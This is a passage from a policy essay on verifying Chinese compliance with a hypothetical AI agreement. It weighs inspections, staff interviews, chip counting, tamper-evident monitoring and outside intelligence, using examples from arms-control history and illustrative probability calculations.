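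The findings on chemical weapons are similarly cautious. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) certified that Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria were violating the Convention. For China, it said only that the United States "cannot certify" compliance. The concern is that Chinese military researchers have shown interest in toxins and in drugs such as fentanyl, which can incapacitate or kill people when sprayed. The following year's report repeated this and added that the Chinese military had expressed interest in funding the drugs' development and production, according to The Washington Times (2025).

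China rejects all of this. When American diplomats raised fentanyl in November 2023, Chinese officials answered that China doesn't use it for law enforcement. That answer doesn't address whether the army is studying it. China has also joined Iran, Russia and Syria in arguing that the Convention lets each state choose its own methods of law enforcement, including toxic chemicals in suitable types and quantities.

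Other replies have been more general. Global Times (2023) reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of smearing China and told it to answer questions about its own compliance. Another Chinese official called the same US report "completely unfounded and purely fabricated", according to China Daily. A year later, a Chinese embassy spokesman in Washington called the biological weapons finding false and part of an American geopolitical agenda, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

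These findings are weak evidence about inspections. They come from a rival government that keeps much of its intelligence classified, and they include no allegation that China fooled inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly visit declared factories in China, while the American concerns are mainly about military laboratories, so China can have a good inspection record and still leave the United States with serious doubts.

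### The WHO mission to Wuhan

The World Health Organization's 2021 mission to Wuhan is better evidence of how a host can limit what foreigners learn. The field visit ran from 14 January to 10 February, according to the WHO's *Press briefing by the international team* (2021). The visitors spent about half of that time in quarantine.

A member of the WHO team investigating the origins of Covid-19 said that China refused to give the team raw data on the earliest known cases, according to The Business Standard's *Data withheld from WHO team probing Covid-19 origins in China*. The team received summaries and analyses instead. Someone has to decide what goes into a summary, and a reader can't check those decisions without the underlying records. AI inspectors would have the same problem if they received a table of a company's training runs without the logs used to make it.

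Chinese experts also co-wrote the mission's report, which called a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely". The mission's leader, Peter Ben Embarek, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had resisted any mention of the laboratory theory. He said they agreed to include it on condition that the report didn't recommend specific studies to pursue it.

When the report came out, WHO director-general Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said he did not think the assessment had been "extensive enough" (Fortune, 2021). The United States, Japan, Britain and other governments jointly criticised it.

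China still hadn't supplied much of the missing information four years later. The WHO (2025) said it had asked for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about animals sold at Wuhan's markets, and information about work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. China had shared none of it with the WHO or its scientific advisers.

Other governments have disappointed the WHO too. Its advisers asked China, Germany and the United States about an unpublished intelligence report and hadn't received the information they needed, according to Health Policy Watch. But that request concerned one report, while China controlled most of the original evidence.

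The mission wasn't a treaty inspection, so its members had no right to enter a laboratory or demand a file, and they had to negotiate their programme with China. An AI agreement could give inspectors much stronger rights. The episode doesn't show that China was hiding a laboratory accident, since the WHO's advisers concluded in 2025 that the available evidence pointed towards an animal origin. A secretive government may withhold even data that would clear it, which makes refusals hard to interpret.

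Officials also didn't seem to need the intelligence law to control most of the information about the new virus. On 3 January 2020 China's National Health Commission issued an ordinary administrative notice ordering laboratories to hand over or destroy their samples and not to publish results without permission. The same day, at a police station in Wuhan, officers reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease.

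### What a clean inspection is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much help with concealment matters. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 20% chance that China is violating an AI agreement, and inspectors visit and find nothing. Suppose also that the inspectors never raise a false alarm, so they always find nothing if China is complying.

Now imagine 100 cases like this. China is honest in 80 of them and cheating in 20. If inspectors would catch 80% of violations, they miss four of the 20. There are then 84 clean results, four of which are wrong, so a clean result leaves about a 5% chance of a violation. In general, if *p* is the chance of a violation before the inspection and *d* is the share of violations that inspectors would catch:

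chance of a violation after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

| Violations inspectors would catch | Violations missed, out of 20 | Clean results, out of 100 | Chance of a violation after a clean result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 | 84 | About 5% |
| 60% | 8 | 88 | About 9% |
| 20% | 16 | 96 | About 17% |

If the state's help with concealment cuts the detection rate from 80% to 20%, a clean inspection lowers the estimated chance of a violation only from 20% to 17%. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but the example shows why the compulsion laws should affect an observer's estimate of *d*, the detection rate. The laws are a much weaker reason to raise *p*, the estimated chance of a violation before the inspection, because that depends mainly on whether China's leaders want to cheat.

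Repeating an inspection helps less than it seems to, because every visit can miss a violation for the same reason. Seven clean inspections, each with a 20% chance of catching a violation, would reassure the United States about as much as one with an 80% chance, but only if the inspections were independent. If the government has left a cluster out of its declaration and inspectors visit only declared sites, every visit will miss it.

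The type of violation matters too. Suppose that half of the 20 violations are by companies acting alone, where inspectors catch 80%, and half are directed by the state, where they catch 20%. Inspectors would miss two violations by companies and eight by the state. After a clean result, there would still be an 11% chance of a violation, and a four-in-five chance that any such violation was state-directed. Inspections would mostly have ruled out cheating by companies acting alone, which the Chinese government also wants to stop.

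Real inspections raise false alarms, for example when a company mislabels a job. Suppose rivals initially see a 20% chance that China is violating the agreement, and inspectors wrongly accuse it 5% of the time when it is complying. An alarm would then mean an 80% chance of a violation if inspectors caught 80% of violations, but only a 50% chance if they caught 20%. State help with concealment lowers the share of violations caught, so it makes both accusations and clean results less convincing.

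### Does the law make any difference?

Supporters of verification can reply that a sound system already assumes the inspected state may lie, an assumption made by both Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart. If a method works even when a government is willing to forge its logs, a law about helping spies doesn't make it less reliable. Chinese officials can also get cooperation and silence without that law, as they did in Wuhan.

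The reply works well for physical measurements. A power meter that inspectors have installed and sealed gives the same reading whether the engineer next to it is helping the ministry willingly or under compulsion. The reply also works against the view that repealing Article 7 would solve the problem.

It works much less well for methods that depend on people. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes is unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Interviews have a similar weakness, because accomplices may be able to lie undetected. Laws that punish talking and let officials direct a company's staff make both problems worse.

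Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note that both have strong precedents. They may be right about countries where someone who reports a violation can find a lawyer and a new job, but for China the caution of Baker and colleagues seems better justified.

This problem is more serious for an agreement signed soon, because it would have to rely on the methods based on people, which need the least preparation but are also the ones Chinese law weakens most.

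### American secrecy

Chinese officials can fairly reply that the United States also keeps secrets and compels its companies. Barack Obama's 2009 executive order on classification lets the government classify information that it owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. The order doesn't cover a private developer's training logs by default, but a defence contract could bring them under it. An employee who leaked them could then face prosecution under the Espionage Act.

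American companies have also kept secrets that their government imposed on them. From 2006, a secret court ordered telephone companies to give the National Security Agency records of nearly all their customers' calls. The public got its first proof in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked one of the orders. Judges and congressional committees oversaw the programme, but it still stayed mostly hidden for seven years.

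The United States has reserved the right to turn inspectors away, too. Its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The Senate also approved the Convention on the condition that samples inspectors collect in the United States don't leave the country for analysis. If China wrote similar exceptions into an AI agreement, American negotiators would probably call them loopholes.

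China has reasons of its own to be suspicious:

- In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Six weeks later the New York Times revealed that the CIA had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, saying that the work was defensive.
- In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.
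- In 2014 documents from Snowden showed that the National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers.

Chinese diplomats often use the first of these. Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, called a verification mechanism the most effective way to ensure compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The American position may be changing, since Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention, using AI for verification. Neither statement commits a government to opening a particular laboratory.

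The comparison with the United States is a good argument for safeguards on inspections in both countries. But it is a poor reason to believe a Chinese inspection, because an agreement is harder to verify when both hosts can deceive inspectors.

Even so, Chinese intelligence officers can learn much more about secret government programmes from the American press than American officers can from the Chinese press. The New York Times, for example, could investigate the CIA's germ bomb and publish what it found. But journalists found out about the bomb only after the CIA had tested it, and the telephone programme ran for seven years, so China couldn't rely on the American press to expose a training run in time.

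### Inspections that the host can't prepare for

Inspectors depend less on the host government if they choose where to go. A government that chooses the sites can prepare a few buildings and keep the forbidden work elsewhere, instead of having to make every building presentable. The American audit inspectors already choose which Chinese firms and files to examine, although they gave notice before their first visit.

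The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting one member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another. The Convention's inspectorate is responsible for carrying these out (United Nations, 2025). The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and can then take up to 108 hours to let it into the site. In those five days, the host could end a training run and delete the logs, but it could not move thousands of chips unnoticed, especially as inspectors can watch the exits while they wait. An AI agreement would need faster access or some way to protect the records before the team arrives.

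Another problem with challenge inspections is that no member requested one in the Convention's first 27 years. The State Department says it prefers to try diplomacy first in most cases, and asking for an inspection is close to a public accusation. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, avoided this by giving each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, so a visit was routine and did not imply an accusation. An annual quota like this would suit an AI agreement better, at least for declared data centres.

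### Interviews and protection for staff

In private interviews, with no official in the room, inspectors can ask several engineers the same questions separately and look for contradictions, which are harder to prevent when the engineers can't hear each other's answers. The host can still coach people beforehand and question them afterwards. Inspectors can make retaliation harder by interviewing many employees, including some they choose at random, so that officials don't know who said what.

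Iraq shows how difficult it is to interview staff privately. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis without government observers, and to take them abroad with their families. Few scientists agreed to private interviews, and the inspectors took none abroad before the war began in March 2003. Many people in Washington treated this reluctance as a sign of guilt. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons, so frightened staff are not good evidence that a government is hiding something.

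Interviews abroad would be even harder to arrange with China now, because AI staff and their families need approval to travel. The government could also put pressure on an engineer abroad through parents who stayed in Hangzhou.

Protecting staff who report violations could matter a lot if a violation needed many people. In another invented example, a secret training run has 100 participants, each with a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 63%. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to about 10%. A programme that offered safe contact, asylum and money could raise it again. Governments would respond by using fewer people and choosing them more carefully, and AI tools that replace engineers will make that easier.

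Baker and colleagues suggest keeping staff reporting programmes narrow and non-public. Staff would report only violations of the agreement, and only to the verifiers. This should make the idea easier for China to accept, since engineers who used the channel wouldn't be making model weights public. But no country has tested such a programme on an AI developer whose own government was protecting it.

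### Counting chips and sealing the evidence

Counting chips relies on physical evidence instead of testimony, and some of the evidence is outside China. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips and their supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies can make advanced chips. Inspectors could compare serial numbers in a Chinese data centre with foreign manufacturers' records. If a manufacturer had shipped 10,000 chips and inspectors could find only 8,000, the Chinese government would have to explain the missing 2,000.

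Smuggled chips and chips made in China weaken this check. When chips are smuggled, the seller's records may list a false buyer. When chips are made in China, the records belong to companies that Chinese officials can direct, so inspectors would also need access to the factories. The method also can't show what chips are doing, only where they are.

Inspectors need monitoring equipment that the host can't alter without leaving signs. The simplest version is a sealed camera that shows whether anyone has removed chips. Data centres could also send the inspectorate a digital fingerprint of their logs every day. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal what the logs contain, but it would no longer match them if someone edited them later. Inspectors could then detect edits made during the five-day delay in a challenge inspection, but not logs that were false from the beginning.

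Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of device that could catch false logs. A network tap copies the data passing between chips and checks it against the work the company declared. Analog sensors measure signals such as electricity use, which show roughly how much computing took place. Verifiers then re-run part of the declared work on separate chips that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. Ordering the company's engineers to lie would achieve little, because these checks don't rely on their word.

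Chemical inspectors do something similar with samples. According to the United Nations document, they use a network of independent laboratories that must pass regular tests to keep their status. For AI, the hard part is finding a site and machines that neither government could have tampered with. The company would also have to let some of its code and data be re-run there, which might need approval under China's blocking rules.

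Another option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. Such a group can run a model that answers customers' questions, but it is not much use in a large training run spread over many groups. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables, but they wouldn't have to see the company's code or trust its account of its work.

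These methods are at very different stages of development. Chip counts and cameras are ready now. Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing technology would be enough for the connection limits. Nobody has shown that the network taps, sensors and trusted clusters work against a hostile government, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that Shih and colleagues proposed in November 2026 also need more testing.

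### Watching from outside

National technical means depend least on the host, but they can produce evidence that is hard to interpret. In February 2026 the United States accused China of having secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. China allegedly set off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

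A US official said that a monitoring station in neighbouring Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75, according to Newsday. China denies carrying out a nuclear test. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, noted eleven days after the accusation that no other government had confirmed it. China had no control over the station and couldn't stop it from recording the event, but the recording alone didn't convince other countries that it was a nuclear explosion.

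Monitoring equipment inside a country would be easier to argue about because the host controls the building and its power supply. An AI agreement should specify what happens when a sensor stops transmitting, because otherwise each side will invent an explanation that suits it.

Unlike underground nuclear tests, training runs don't produce seismic signals, so outside observers would have to rely on satellite images, purchasing records, intercepted messages and human sources. Baker and colleagues point out that intelligence work is more adversarial than other kinds of verification and harder for third parties to check. A government that has stolen evidence of a violation may also not want to reveal how it did so.

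Still, even mediocre outside evidence is valuable. In the earlier example, the chance of cheating remained 17% after inspectors who catch only 20% of violations found nothing. Suppose intelligence agencies would independently catch half of the violations that the inspectors missed. Together they would catch 60%, and if neither found anything, the chance of cheating would fall to 9%. The most useful second source is one that the Chinese government can't influence in the same way as the first.

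### What China could change in its laws

China could make its promises more believable by changing the laws that make witnesses unreliable. The most important change would be to protect anyone who gives inspectors truthful information about activities the agreement covers. The protection would have to override the State Secrets Law, the Counter-Espionage Law and the secrecy duty in the National Intelligence Law, since an engineer protected from only two of them could still go to prison under the third. It should also cover remarks that go beyond the government's approved answers.

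The legislature could also forbid officials to use any compulsory power to mislead inspectors, and make it a crime to order a company to do so. The ban would have to cover military intelligence. A company could then cite a specific article when refusing such an order, which would be a clearer basis for refusal than the current wording, "in accordance with law".

Other changes would be more technical. The government could exempt interviewees and their families from the travel approvals, and approve the release of agreed records in advance. It could also state that the national security clause in Article 31 of the Foreign Relations Law doesn't excuse anyone from admitting inspectors.

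Leaders willing to order a secret training run would also be willing to ignore these laws. Chinese courts couldn't stop them, and a secret Party instruction might override the published text. A new statute would therefore do little by itself to help inspectors find a state-directed violation.

Protections for interviewees could do more if breaking them had consequences under the agreement. Negotiators could write the protections into the agreement and treat the prosecution or disappearance of an interviewee as a violation, even if no one proved that a forbidden run had taken place. Baker and colleagues note that states can define a refusal to cooperate as a breach of procedure, and that nuclear inspections are a precedent for presuming the worst when a country refuses. Inspectors could also have the right to interview the same engineers again a year later, which would not prevent China's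 leaders from punishing someone for talking but would make the punishment harder to hide.

China would probably demand the same from the United States, with good reason. Congress could start by removing the president's right to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, at least for the data centres the agreement covers. American engineers who told Chinese inspectors about an undeclared cluster would need protection from prosecution under the Espionage Act. Most members of Congress would find these changes hard to support, and equivalent changes would be at least as hard for the Chinese leadership to accept.
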